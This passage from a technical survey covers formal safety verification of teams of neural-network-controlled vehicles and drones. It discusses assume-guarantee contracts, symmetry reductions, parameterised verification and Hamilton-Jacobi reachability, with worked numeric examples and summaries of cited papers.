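These proofs concern trained networks, but each covers only one decision. To be useful to another aircraft, the contract would also have to limit where the first aircraft flies, which requires reachable sets. The proved regions also leave parts of the input space uncovered. Păsăreanu and colleagues sketch a braking system whose network classifies traffic lights, and combine the network's contract with one that makes the car stop within 3 seconds of a "red" output. The conclusion holds only for images inside the proved regions, so they suggest monitoring the inputs during operation and triggering a safe fallback whenever one lies outside.

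One can also derive an assumption about the network from the rest of the system. The *weakest assumption* is the least demanding condition on a component under which the system stays safe. For example, a follower that always moves 2 units avoids a collision exactly when the leader has moved more than 2k − 3 units in total after every step k. Requiring the leader to move 2 units at every step would ensure safety, but it would exclude other safe leaders. In 2023, Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and Yu automated this calculation for systems in which a neural network interprets camera images. They analyse the system without the network and derive all sequences of network outputs that keep it safe. The assumption can then be used to monitor the network at run time or to set requirements for training and testing. Their analysis does not prove that the network meets the assumption.

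*Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2024) trains components to satisfy their contracts using reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The method writes each component's contract as a rule about sequences of events and converts it into a reward. Each component then learns separately, under assumptions about its neighbours. Combining the components' probabilities of keeping their contracts gives a lower bound on the probability that the whole system succeeds. The bound is a guarantee only if those probabilities are known. For a network after a finite amount of training, they are estimates, so the trained policies still need separate verification.

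Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, extend contracts to teams whose members have different abilities. A contract specifies a subtask, a time limit, a required probability of success, a rule for choosing the next subtask, and an automaton that tracks progress. Contracts aren't tied to particular agents, so any agent that can meet one may take it on. Their algorithm repeatedly assigns the contracts, trains the chosen agents, estimates their success rates and adjusts the requirements.

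In one test, three agents that move like a chess king, knight and rook must open gates in a maze by standing on pressure plates. After about 940,000 training steps, the king's estimated success rate on one subtask was still 1%, and the algorithm switched the team to another route. On three other benchmarks, with five training runs per benchmark, the teams succeeded in every final test. In short timing runs, the training loop took 1.1 to 132 seconds, compared with 10 to 1,447 seconds for the alternatives. These runs had a fixed training budget, so they do not measure the time needed to reach a given success rate.

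The policies are tables that list a value for each state and action, not neural networks. Klukas and Neary define a contract's success probability as the worst case over all states in which the subtask may begin, but they estimate it from 128 simulated episodes and state that the estimates are not certified. Even if all 128 episodes succeeded, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, would guarantee only a success probability of at least 89%, with 95% confidence. That figure is also an average over the sampled starting states, while the contracts in the maze require between 97% and 100% from the worst starting state.

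The composition theorem avoids circular reasoning by allowing only one subtask to run at a time. Agents not involved in that subtask must follow an idle policy that does not interfere with it. The theorem does not apply to agents avoiding a collision, because they all act at once. Klukas and Neary leave simultaneous subtasks to future work.

Gates and colleagues' vehicle platoon therefore comes closest to a team of neural agents with verified contracts. The verifier analysed every vehicle's trained network, but the guarantees cover only five steps and omit the relationship between the vehicles' speeds.

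### Hard-to-find promises and agents that make none

The most common objection to contracts is that they replace one hard problem with another. Păsăreanu and colleagues call finding suitable assumptions a difficult manual process, and Ghasemi and colleagues write that designing contracts is much harder than using them, especially when the promises are circular. The methods above solve this problem only for some systems. Forward reachability needs no search, since it computes each promise from the previous ones, but the promises may become too loose to be useful. A search can find promises that hold forever, but it is efficient only when the dynamics are simple. With trained policies, every candidate promise requires a new round of network verification. If a promise fails, the verifier also has to work out whether the cause is the policy or a neighbour's promise that was too weak.

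Another objection is that an opponent, such as a rival drone or a human driver, has no obligation to satisfy a contract, and nobody can verify its policy. The proof can still assume physical limits on the opponent, such as a maximum speed or acceleration. In the theorem of Chen and colleagues, these limits belong with the assumptions about outside disturbances, which the proof takes as given.

Such an assumption can be wrong. In the two-vehicle example, suppose that the leader can also reverse by 1 unit per step. The follower's policy, max(d, 0), gives 0, so the follower stands still while the leader backs into it, closing the gap in three steps. The follower has kept its contract, which did not cover reversing. If the verifier adds reversing to the assumption, the promise "I move exactly as far as you" becomes false and the proof correctly fails. Allowing the other agent everything it could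 physically do may make safety impossible to prove, as Julian and Kochenderfer found when the other aircraft could match the first one's speed.

Contracts are therefore best suited to agents under common control, such as a company's fleet or a platoon that uses a shared standard. For those agents, shields built agent by agent can also enforce a promise during operation, as a later section explains. Some promises also depend on messages arriving, as with the boxes that the quadrotors of Phillips and colleagues broadcast. The section on communication covers this problem. For opponents, the next step is to calculate what they could do in the worst case, which Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does directly.

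## Symmetry and teams of identical agents

Agents under common control are often identical. A company's drones may have the same motors and, under *parameter sharing*, run copies of the same trained network. Verifying each drone separately at every place on the map repeats nearly the same calculation many times. A *symmetry* is a change to the scene that does not affect how the system behaves, so one proof can cover both the original and changed scenes.

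A system has *spatial symmetry* if shifting or rotating the whole scene leaves its dynamics unchanged, and *permutation symmetry* if swapping two agents does. Two drones with different engines over the open sea have only spatial symmetry, while identical drones in a room with a fixed pillar have only permutation symmetry.

### What a symmetry requires

The same equation defines both. Let F(x) be the joint state one step after x, with the policies included, and let γ be an invertible map that changes the joint state, for example by adding 100 to every position or by exchanging the states of agents 1 and 2. Then γ is a symmetry if, for every x,

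F(γ(x)) = γ(F(x)).

If Rₖ is the reachable set from X₀ after k steps, then γ(Rₖ) is the reachable set from γ(X₀) after k steps. The set Rₖ avoids a forbidden set U exactly when γ(Rₖ) avoids γ(U). A proof that the system avoids U when it starts in X₀ therefore also proves that it avoids γ(U) when it starts in γ(X₀).

| | Shifting or rotating the scene | Swapping two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The same everywhere and in every direction, with no local wind | The same for both agents |
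| Policy | Uses relative positions, including that of the goal | The same network for both, which ignores the order of its neighbours |
| Specification | Obstacles and starting set move with the scene | Starting set and forbidden set stay the same after the swap |

The two-vehicle example has spatial symmetry because adding 100 to both positions leaves both displacements unchanged. It lacks permutation symmetry because the follower copies the leader and the leader ignores the follower.

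The equation has to hold exactly. Training a network on many shifted copies of a scene usually makes it react almost the same way everywhere, but a proof that relies on symmetry would then need a bound on the remaining difference. Giving the network relative positions instead of absolute ones makes it exactly symmetric under shifts. If each agent also measures those positions relative to its heading, the network is symmetric under rotations too. The ReBAR networks take absolute positions as input, so they do not have this built-in symmetry.

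### Reusing reachable sets

*Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations* (Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues, 2019) applies spatial symmetry to aircraft that fly along a series of waypoints. An aircraft's state consists of its speed, heading and position, and its equations of motion, dx/dt = f(x, p), depend on the current leg p of the route. For each leg, the method moves the origin to the destination waypoint and rotates the axes so that the leg lies along one of them. Every leg then becomes the same task of flying to the origin, and the paper calls this common form the *virtual system*.

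In continuous time, the symmetry condition is

(∂γ/∂x) f(x, p) = f(γ(x), ρ(p)),

where ρ(p) is the leg after the same shift and rotation. By the chain rule, the left side is the rate of change of γ(x). The condition therefore ensures that a moved trajectory obeys the equations for the moved leg, and one can check it from the equations without computing any trajectory.

Their tool, CacheReach, handles each leg in four steps:

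1. Convert the leg's starting set to virtual coordinates and divide it into grid cells.
2. Look up each cell in a cache of reachable sets that earlier legs or other aircraft needed.
3. Compute the missing sets with an existing reachability tool and store them.
4. Convert the result back to real coordinates and find the states in which the aircraft can start the next leg.

The algorithm can also store verdicts. A stored "safe" verdict applies to a new case if, in virtual coordinates, the new starting set and obstacle lie inside the stored ones, and the new time limit is no longer than the stored one.

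For three agents with simple linear dynamics, the cache reduced the computing time from 0.52 to 0.19 minutes, a saving of 64% (the paper's summary gives up to 66%). For three aircraft, the time fell from 15.5 to 10.6 minutes. The benefit depends on how often similar legs recur. A single aircraft could reuse only 3% of its sets, compared with 24% for three aircraft, and for a single linear agent the cache took more time than it saved. None of these agents react to one another. CacheReach computes each agent's sets separately and then checks whether any two overlap at the same time. The timings exclude this check.

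For agents that do react to one another, spatial symmetry can reduce the number of variables. *Symmetry Abstractions for Hybrid Systems and their Applications* (Sibai and Mitra, 2020) describes earlier work by Maidens and colleagues on whether two vehicles that move forward and steer would collide. Each vehicle has a position and a heading, so the pair has six state variables, but only three are needed to describe one vehicle's state relative to the other's. Switching to these relative states made the backward reachability calculation orders of magnitude faster.

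### Routes without an end

If a vehicle keeps flying away from its start, its reachable set keeps growing, but in virtual coordinates the set may stop growing. Suppose an aircraft follows an endless S-shaped route, with a building in the same relative position beside every leg, and starts every leg from the same relative region. Checking one leg then covers all of them. The 2019 paper justifies this conclusion if no new situation can arise, but its tool does not check that condition.

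Sibai and Mitra supply the check. They merge all legs that look the same in virtual coordinates into one *kind* of leg, and store a starting set K and a reachable set R for each kind. The calculation is finished when K contains

- the converted initial states, if the route begins with this kind of leg, and
- every state in which the vehicle can enter this kind of leg from another one, converted to the new leg's coordinates.

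Together, the sets K form an inductive invariant at the start of each leg, so every later leg stays within the stored sets, even on an infinite route. Safety also requires that no converted copy of R touches an obstacle. Checking this for an infinite route takes a solver that searches over all legs, and the implementation covers only finite routes.

Merging adds states that never occur. If two corners of a route are of the same kind, the merged model allows the vehicle to arrive at one corner and leave from the other. Sibai and Mitra measured this effect on an S-shaped route with 16 legs. The error column gives the average increase in the volume of the starting sets, relative to a calculation without symmetry.

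| Method | Symmetry | Sets computed | Time (minutes) | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No symmetry | None | 18,591 | 1.3 | 0% |
| Cache | Shifts | 6,831 | 0.8 | 0% |
| Cache | Shifts and rotations | 2,421 | 0.32 | 49% |
| Merged legs | Shifts | 1,749 | 0.14 | 23% |
| Merged legs | Shifts and rotations | 1,513 | 0.14 | 141% |

Adding rotations to the merged legs saved no time and made the error six times as large. These tests used a simulated run with a box around each point instead of a real reachability tool, so the comparison between methods is informative, but the resulting sets are not proofs.

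*SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2020) limits the error by merging first and splitting only where necessary. If the reachable sets for one kind of leg touch an obstacle, the tool divides that kind in two and tries again. It stops without a proof only when no useful split remains. According to the paper, any scenario provable without merging is also provable this way. SceneChecker was up to 20 times as fast as the reachability tools it builds on. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, it ran 13 times as fast with merging and splitting as without them.

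Each scenario has only one vehicle. SceneChecker also relies on the user to supply correct symmetries and does not check them. If a vehicle is available only as a simulator, the paper suggests testing the symmetry condition on samples, but a symmetry that holds only at the sampled points can make the result unsound.

*Verse* covers agents that react to one another. It saves time by following only the combinations of modes (such as "cruise" or "change lane") that some run can reach, instead of listing all of them in advance. It verified a scenario with 7 agents and 37 modes in 90 seconds. On two multi-agent benchmarks it was about ten times as fast as JuliaReach, another reachability tool, but its reachable sets were looser.

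### Counting agents instead of naming them

A team of 20 agents has 190 pairs, but if the agents are fully interchangeable, verifying one pair is enough. If agents 7 and 12 could collide in some run, renaming them 1 and 2 would give another possible run in which agents 1 and 2 collide. So if agents 1 and 2 can never collide, no pair can. If the ten agents in the ReBAR-MA experiment met all the conditions for swapping, verifying one pair instead of 45 would reduce the computation from about 4 hours to 5 minutes.

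The savings are larger for joint modes. Suppose each of the 20 agents is in one of five modes.

| What the verifier records | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| The mode of each agent | 5²⁰, about 95 trillion |
| The number of agents in each mode | 10,626 |
| The modes that contain at least one agent | 31 |

The second row is the number of ways to write 20 as a sum of five counts, which is 24 choose 4. *Counter abstraction* replaces the list of modes with these counts. It is exact if an agent's next mode depends only on its own mode and on the counts. It cannot be used to check a property of one particular agent, such as whether agent 7 ever lands, unless the verifier tracks that agent separately and counts the others.

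Symmetry helps much less with continuous states. If five agents have four state variables each and the verifier divides each variable into 10 intervals, the joint grid has 10²⁰ cells. Treating the agents as interchangeable divides this by 5! = 120, which leaves about 8 × 10¹⁷ cells, still in 20 dimensions.

### Proofs for any number of agents

A verifier may not know the size of the team, since agents can join or leave. *Parameterised verification* means checking whether a property holds for every team size n. This sometimes follows directly from contracts. Suppose any number of followers line up behind the leader of the two-vehicle example, 3 units apart, and each satisfies the follower's contract from the previous section with respect to the vehicle in front. Each guarantee implies the next follower's assumption, so all gaps stay at 3 units, however long the platoon is.

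The argument fails if each follower may err by 0.1. The third vehicle may then observe a displacement of 2.1, outside the assumed range of 0 to 2, and the range of possible displacements widens with each further vehicle. An assumption that remains true from one agent to the next is an example of a *network invariant*. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) note in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* that such an invariant may not exist and that finding one is not automatic.

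Another approach uses a *cutoff*, a team size c such that a property that holds for c agents also holds for every larger team. No algorithm can solve the parameterised problem in general, so this approach restricts the agents. All agents are copies of one template with finitely many states. At each step, either one agent acts alone or all agents perform the same action together, and an agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. Under these restrictions, the cutoff for properties that must hold in every run is the number of agent variables in the property. "No robot ever halts in the restricted zone" mentions one robot at a time, so checking one robot is enough. A property about every pair of robots requires checking two.

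The proof compares a team of n agents with its first c members:

- Any run of the large team gives a run of the small one. When one of the additional agents acts alone, the small team simply waits, which the model always allows.
- Any run of the small team gives a run of the large one. The additional agents copy agent 1, so they can join every shared action that agent 1 can join.

Because the copying takes extra steps, the logic leaves out the "at the next step" operator, which could otherwise be used to count the agents.

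In their example, each robot moves along its own track with a position sensor that may be off by one, and halts when the reading reaches 3. The property is that a halted robot knows every other robot is in the goal region, meaning that the others are there in every reachable state in which the halted robot's own state is the same. Two robots have 201 joint states, and checking them took less than 0.1 seconds. Checking 30 robots directly took 18 seconds, 60 took 868 seconds, and 90 exceeded the one-hour limit.

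These restrictions exclude collision avoidance, where an agent's next move depends on where the others are.

### Neural agents in any number

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends parameterised verification to agents with neural networks. The network turns an agent's own state and the environment's state into a percept, and a hand-written rule lists the actions allowed for that percept. The agent's next state depends on its own action, the environment's action, and the *set* of actions that the team performed. An agent can therefore be affected by whether anyone performed a given action, but not by who did or how many did.

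Because numbers don't matter, one abstract agent can represent all the others. This *zero-one agent* records which states contain at least one agent, as in the last row of the table of modes. To check a property of any m agents, the verifier combines m ordinary agents, one zero-one agent and the environment.

The method covers only properties over a fixed number of steps, because the problem is undecidable without such a limit. For these properties it is sound and complete. A property of all runs holds for every team size if and only if it holds for the abstract system and for a team of m agents. For a property that only some run must satisfy, the verifier finds the smallest team that can reproduce all behaviour of the abstract system up to the step limit, then checks every team size from m up to that one.

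The experiment is a game in which a colony needs a guard. Agents start with 3 health points and can have at most 4. An agent that guards loses 2 points. An agent that rests gains 1 point if somebody guards and loses 3 if nobody does. All agents share a network that takes the agent's health as its only input and has two hidden layers of four neurons. The network was trained with four agents.

Kouvaros and colleagues asked whether any two agents can both be alive after k steps in at least one run. For k = 2, this holds for every colony of two or more agents. For k = 3, 4 and 5, it fails for two agents but holds for every colony of three or more. The check for three agents and five steps took 133 seconds, while direct checks of six agents with k = 4 or more timed out after an hour.

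The result for three agents can be extended by hand. The proof for k = 2 shows that the network allows agents with 3 or 4 points to guard, because no other choice keeps two agents alive that long. Three agents can therefore take turns guarding. Their health goes from (3, 3, 3) to (1, 4, 4), (2, 2, 4), (3, 3, 2), (1, 4, 3) and back to (2, 2, 4), so the cycle can repeat forever.

This shows only that survival is possible. Kouvaros and colleagues checked whether agents survive in *every* run and found that this fails after a single step, because agents that are allowed to guard may all choose to rest. So although the paper gives a sound and complete method for verifying safety properties of any number of neural agents, its experiment does not include a safety property that holds.

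### When a shared network is symmetric

Parameter sharing alone does not make agents interchangeable. Three common design choices break permutation symmetry.

A network with a fixed input order can respond differently when identical neighbours trade places. Suppose an agent's network takes the gaps to two neighbours, g₁ and g₂, as inputs, and the agent moves max(g₁ − 1, 0). With g₁ = 3 and g₂ = 1 it moves 2 units, but if the neighbours trade places it stands still. Sorting neighbours by distance restores the symmetry, but it can make the policy discontinuous if the network also takes their velocities as inputs. When two neighbours become equally distant, their velocities switch inputs and the action can jump.

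Designers sometimes give each agent's number to the shared network so that agents can specialise. Agents 3 and 7 may then behave differently in the same situation, so each of the 190 pairs in a team of 20 may need its own check.

If each agent has its own destination, swapping two agents without their destinations changes the team's behavior. The verifier can include the destination in each agent's state so that it is swapped along with the agent. One calculation then covers every pair of agents, but it has more variables and must hold for all allowed destinations.

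A network stays symmetric if it combines its neighbours by an operation that ignores order, such as a sum or a maximum:

uᵢ = φ(xᵢ, Σⱼ h(xᵢ, xⱼ)),

where h and φ are small networks and j runs over the neighbours of agent i. This is a graph neural network with one layer, and it accepts any number of neighbours. If an agent in a team of 20 can have up to four neighbours, there are 5,036 possible sets of neighbours but only five cases to verify, one for each number from zero to four. For each case, a method like that of Tumlin and colleagues could bound the network's output on a fixed graph, and the verifier would then propagate the agents' motion as before.

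Geometry can limit the number of cases for a team of any size. If drones in a plane always stay at least 1 unit apart and sense others up to 2 units away, discs of radius ½ centred on a drone and its neighbours do not overlap, and all lie within 2.5 units of that drone. At most 25 such discs fit, so a drone has at most 24 neighbours. This limit assumes the separation that the proof is meant to establish, but the reasoning is sound with the same one-step delay that repairs circular contracts. The section on barrier functions covers learned certificates that use the same graph structure.

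### One damaged drone

Suppose that one drone in a team of 20 has a damaged motor and can brake only half as hard as the others. All 20 run the same policy, which doesn't account for the damage. Two drones approach head-on at 4 units per second each, and the policy starts to brake when they are 9 units apart. A healthy drone brakes at 2 units per second squared and needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 units to stop, so two healthy drones stop with 1 unit to spare. The damaged drone needs 8 units, so it and a healthy drone need 12 units in total and collide. A proof that healthy pairs don't collide is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this pair.

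Most of the symmetry remains, however. The 19 healthy drones are still interchangeable, so there are two kinds of pair, healthy–healthy (171 pairs) and healthy–damaged (19 pairs). With five modes per drone, the verifier tracks the damaged drone's mode separately and counts how many healthy drones are in each mode, which gives 5 × 8,855 = 44,275 cases, about four times as many as before. The same analysis applies whichever drone is damaged, because the drones can be renamed. Spatial symmetry also remains, since the damaged drone behaves the same way everywhere, but that drone needs its own cache of reachable sets.

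If a drone can fail during flight, the verifier can add "damaged" to the state of every drone, so that all 20 are copies of one template again. But the zero-one agent records only whether damaged drones exist, not how many. A proof would therefore have to cover a team in which nearly every drone is damaged, and could fail even if the team handles one failure safely. In the model of Kouvaros and colleagues, the environment is the only component that is not a copy of the template, so it could represent the single damaged drone. But the environment has no neural perception, so explicit rules would have to replace the drone's network. For teams without neural networks, Kouvaros and colleagues cite 2018 work on calculating the ratio of faulty agents that a team can tolerate.

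Small differences, such as those in mass or motors between real drones, are easier to handle because one proof can cover every drone that fits the same bounds. When Gates and colleagues allowed the platoon's matrices to vary by 1%, their calculation applied to any vehicle within that range. Widening the range to include half the braking power would also cover the damaged drone, but the verifier would then have to assume that every drone might brake that poorly.

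## Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and the limit set by dimension

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the outcome when one agent acts optimally and everything outside its control, including any opponent's actions, is as unfavorable as possible. It works for general nonlinear dynamics and for unsafe sets of any shape. However, the computation required grows so steeply with the number of state variables that direct calculation is rarely feasible for more than two vehicles.

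### The value function and its equation

Let l(x) be the signed distance from the state x to the unsafe set, positive outside the set and negative inside it. The state changes at the rate f(x, u, d), where u is the agent's action and d is the disturbance, which includes anything the agent doesn't control, such as wind or the steering of another vehicle. The *value function* V(x, t) is the smallest value of l between time t and the end of the horizon T, for a trajectory that starts at x at time t, when u is chosen to make that value as large as possible and d to make it as small as possible.

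Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, give its equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality, as

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, t), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

H(x, t) = max over u, min over d, of ∇V(x, t) · f(x, u, d).

∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with time at a fixed state, and ∇V is the vector of slopes of V along each state variable. The product ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes because the state moves, and H is that rate under the best action and the worst disturbance. If the closest approach is in the future, V is below l and the first expression is zero, so V stays constant along the optimal run. If the closest approach is now, V equals l. The calculation starts from V = l at time T and goes backward in time.

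The states with V(x, t) ≤ 0 form the *backward reachable tube*. From these states, the worst disturbance causes a collision before T whatever the agent does. A state is in the backreachable set, by contrast, if *some* allowed actions lead to a collision. Outside the tube, the agent can always avoid a collision, and the safest action is the u that attains the maximum in H, because it moves the state towards higher values of V.

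A case with two vehicles on a line is small enough to solve by hand. They are a gap g apart and approach each other at closing speed v. The agent can brake at up to 3 units per second squared, and the other vehicle can accelerate towards it at up to 1. Under the best braking and the worst acceleration, v falls by 2 per second, so the gap shrinks by v²/(2 × 2) before the vehicles stop approaching. If the horizon is long enough for that,

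V = g − v²/4 for v > 0.

The value function has slope 1 in g and −v/2 in v. The gap changes at the rate −v and the closing speed at the rate d − u. With d = 1 and u = 3, H = −v − (v/2)(1 − 3) = 0, as the equation requires. H multiplies u by the positive factor v/2, so the safest action is full braking. At a closing speed of 4, the tube contains every gap of 4 or less.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which the disturbance has the advantage of responding to the agent's current action, though not to future ones. A guarantee therefore also holds against an opponent that sees and responds to every move instantly.

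### What the value function does not prove about a trained policy

V describes the best controller, which may not be the trained one. Suppose a network in the same example brakes at only half strength. The required gap then depends on what each vehicle does:

| Behaviour | Closing speed falls by (per second) | Gap needed at closing speed 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both vehicles brake fully | 4 | 2 |
| The agent brakes fully, the other accelerates | 2 | 4 |
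| The agent's network brakes at half strength, the other accelerates | 0.5 | 16 |

At a gap of 9, V is 5, so safety is possible, but the network can still cause a collision. Verifying the network requires replacing the maximum over u with the network's own action. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) defines such a value function for a given policy alongside the solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. The value under a policy cannot exceed the optimal value.

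Two trained agents may avoid a collision even when V is negative. At a gap of 3, the worst-case value is −1, but if both networks brake fully, the agents stop with 1 unit to spare. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* therefore computes two functions for each pair, a worst-case value and a cooperative value that assumes both vehicles act to stay apart. Every pair of policies fails exactly when the cooperative value is below the safety distance.

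### The cost of a grid

Standard solvers store V at every point of a grid over the state space. A vehicle that drives in the plane at constant speed has two position coordinates and a heading. With 100 points per dimension and 8 bytes per point, the memory for one copy of V is:

| Vehicles | Joint dimensions | Memory | Relative dimensions | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 TB | 3 | 8 MB |
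| 3 | 9 | 8 million TB | 6 | 8 TB |
| 4 | 12 | 8 trillion TB | 9 | 8 million TB |

Relative coordinates reduce the grid for a pair of vehicles from a trillion points to a million, but they remove only three dimensions in total, however many vehicles there are. Adding a third vehicle brings the grid back to a trillion points, which take 8 TB to store, and the solver has to update every point at every time step.

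Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit at five dimensions. Some researchers have reached seven with very coarse grids, but numerical errors then build up quickly. Two air taxis that can change speed need five relative dimensions (position, heading and both speeds). *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* reports solving that case within an hour on one graphics card.

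### Splitting a system into subsystems

Suppose two drones have separate thrust along x and y, and they collide when both relative coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The relative state has four dimensions, two positions and two speeds, so a grid with 100 points per dimension has 10⁸ points. An opponent can force a collision at a given instant if and only if it can separately force each relative coordinate into that range at that instant. Two grids of 10⁴ points, one per axis, are therefore enough to compute V, which is the larger of the two values.

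*Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) reconstructs high-dimensional solutions from decoupled subsystems without approximation. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert et al., 2016) extends the idea to subsystems that share states or controls, and computes sets for 6- and 10-dimensional quadrotor models. If a system cannot be split exactly, treating a shared state as a disturbance keeps the result safe but makes it more conservative.

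An agent may be able to avoid a collision at any one instant but have no single manoeuvre that avoids collisions at every instant. The tube can therefore contain states that are not in the set for any single instant.

Each quadrotor model describes a single vehicle. Splitting reduces the dimension of each vehicle's dynamics, but the condition that no two vehicles collide still couples the states of all the vehicles.

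### Planning in order of priority

Sequential path planning removes that link by ranking the vehicles. The top vehicle plans its route as if it were alone, and each lower one treats the vehicles ranked above it as obstacles that move on a known schedule. Ten planar vehicles then need ten three-dimensional calculations instead of one with 30 dimensions (27 in relative coordinates).

*Safe Sequential Path Planning of Multi-Vehicle Systems via Double-Obstacle Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs Variational Inequality* (2014) works through an example with four vehicles. For each vehicle, it computes the set of states from which the vehicle can reach its target without a collision, the optimal control, and the latest time the vehicle can set off. The moving obstacles split the lower-ranked vehicles' sets into disconnected regions, so a lower-ranked vehicle may have to start earlier or from a different place.

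That version assumes no wind and exact knowledge of the higher-ranked vehicles' positions. *Safe Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Imperfect Information* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2016) drops both assumptions and offers three methods, which differ in what information the vehicles share. In *Robust Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Adversarial Intruder* (Chen, Bansal and colleagues, 2016), each vehicle reserves a region of space and time. Computation grows linearly with the number of vehicles, or quadratically if the plan must also withstand one hostile intruder.

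Each vehicle's contract assumes only that higher-priority vehicles stay in their reserved regions, so the assumptions cannot become circular. The guarantee covers only the controllers that the calculation produces. If a trained network steers one of the vehicles, a separate proof is needed that the network keeps it inside its reserved region.

### Why safe pairs do not make a safe team

Without a ranking, computing V for every pair and having each vehicle avoid all the others can fail. In the following case, any two vehicles could avoid colliding with each other, but the whole team can't avoid a collision.

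Three vehicles share a corridor too narrow for passing, and their centres must stay at least 1 unit apart. Vehicle 1 starts at rest at position 0. Vehicle 2 approaches it from 2.8 and vehicle 3 from −2.8, each at 2 units per second. The vehicles cooperate, and each can accelerate or brake at up to 1 unit per second squared.

- *Vehicles 1 and 2.* Vehicle 2 needs 2 units to stop, so it stops at 0.8. If vehicle 1 backs away by at least 0.2, the pair is safe, and it has time to do so.
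- *Vehicles 1 and 3.* By symmetry, vehicle 1 has to move at least 0.2 the other way.
- *Vehicles 2 and 3.* They stop at 0.8 and −0.8, which is 1.6 apart, so the pair is safe.

Vehicle 1 cannot move in both directions at once. Three vehicles need 2 units of corridor and only 1.6 remain, so a violation is certain even though every pairwise value is on the safe side.

The two pairwise results rely on different actions by vehicle 1. By contrast, pairwise checks of fixed policies, such as ReBAR-MA, can be combined into a guarantee for the whole group, as explained in the section on backward sets.

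The literature on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calls states like the one in the corridor *leaky corners*. How to find them without solving the problem for the whole team remains an open question, according to *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*.

### Combining pairwise sets

Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016), in *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, add an integer program on top of the pairwise solutions to decide which vehicle is responsible for avoiding which other. They prove safety for three vehicles with little extra computation. The method also runs with more vehicles, and the overview by Bansal and colleagues shows a simulation with eight, but the proof covers only three. Once the vehicles are in a leaky corner, as in the corridor, no division of responsibility can prevent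 a collision.

Shih and El Ghaoui (2021), in *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets*, start from any method that is safe for K vehicles, where K can be small. They group the vehicles into clusters and control them so that every pair stays safe, both within and across clusters, which guarantees safety for any number of vehicles. They give the previous record as three and four vehicles. *Learning-based Initialization Strategy for Safety of Multi-Vehicle Systems* (2022) gives it as three, and reports that researchers could test teams of four or more but not guarantee their safety. The 2022 count is for "unstructured scenarios", which may explain the difference, since clusters and rankings both impose a structure on the traffic.

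*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* applies pairwise value functions to trained agents. Choi, Aloor, Li and colleagues prove that agent i has a conflict-free escape if two conditions hold:

1. The cooperative value for each neighbour is at least the safety distance.
2. The worst-case value is below the safety distance for at most one neighbour.

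Agent i can then cooperate with that one neighbour, while each of the others is far enough away to avoid agent i whatever agent i does. The corridor fails the second condition because vehicle 1 has two neighbours that are too close to guarantee this. The proof covers only conflicts involving agent i, so its neighbours may still conflict with each other.

Checking both values for all neighbours is expensive, so in practice Choi and colleagues use a distance, the *conflict range*, beyond which the worst-case value is always high enough. Training penalises an agent when more than one neighbour comes inside that range. At run time, a filter built from the cooperative value function corrects the action with respect to the most urgent neighbour only. (The next section explains such filters.)

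For small drones they list a conflict range of 1 metre, which is too short to meet the definition at the drones' top speed. If two drones 1 metre apart fly head-on at 1 m/s each and can brake at 0.5 m/s², they come within the 0.5-metre safety distance in about a quarter of a second, whatever they do.

Choi and colleagues trained policies with four agents and tested them with more. With eight simulated drones, agents were never too close in the recorded moments, compared with about 9% of moments for both a learned and a hand-designed barrier method. With 16 simulated air taxis on two crossing routes, near-collisions occurred in 0.056% of recorded moments. A policy trained without any safety terms had almost the same rate, 0.058%, but its average trip took 987 seconds, compared with 661 for the policy trained with them. Choi and colleagues state that their guarantees cover only pairs of agents.

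### Learning the value function

DeepReach analyzes the whole team at once by replacing the grid with a neural network that takes x and t as inputs and returns V. The network has three hidden layers of 512 neurons. For a nine-dimensional problem, it has about 530,000 weights, while a grid would have 10¹⁸ points.

No correct values are available for training, so Bansal and Tomlin use the equation itself. They sample random states and times and penalise the amount by which the network's output violates the equation. A second penalty forces V to equal l at time T. Without it, the network could learn a constant function below every value of l, which also satisfies the equation. Training begins at T and moves gradually to earlier times. The first penalty contains the slopes of V, which ReLU networks represent poorly because their slopes are constant on each linear piece. DeepReach therefore uses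 sine activation functions. ReLU and two other common choices gave errors about ten times as large.

| Problem | Dimensions | Training time (hours) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative coordinates | 3 | 16 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The same vehicles, joint state | 6 | 17 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One pursuer and two evaders | 9 | 20 | no reference solution |
| Two cars passing a stranded car | 10 | 25 | no reference solution |

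Training time hardly rises with dimension, but the first two rows describe the same game, so the function to learn is equally complicated in both. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect training time to stay this insensitive to dimension in general.

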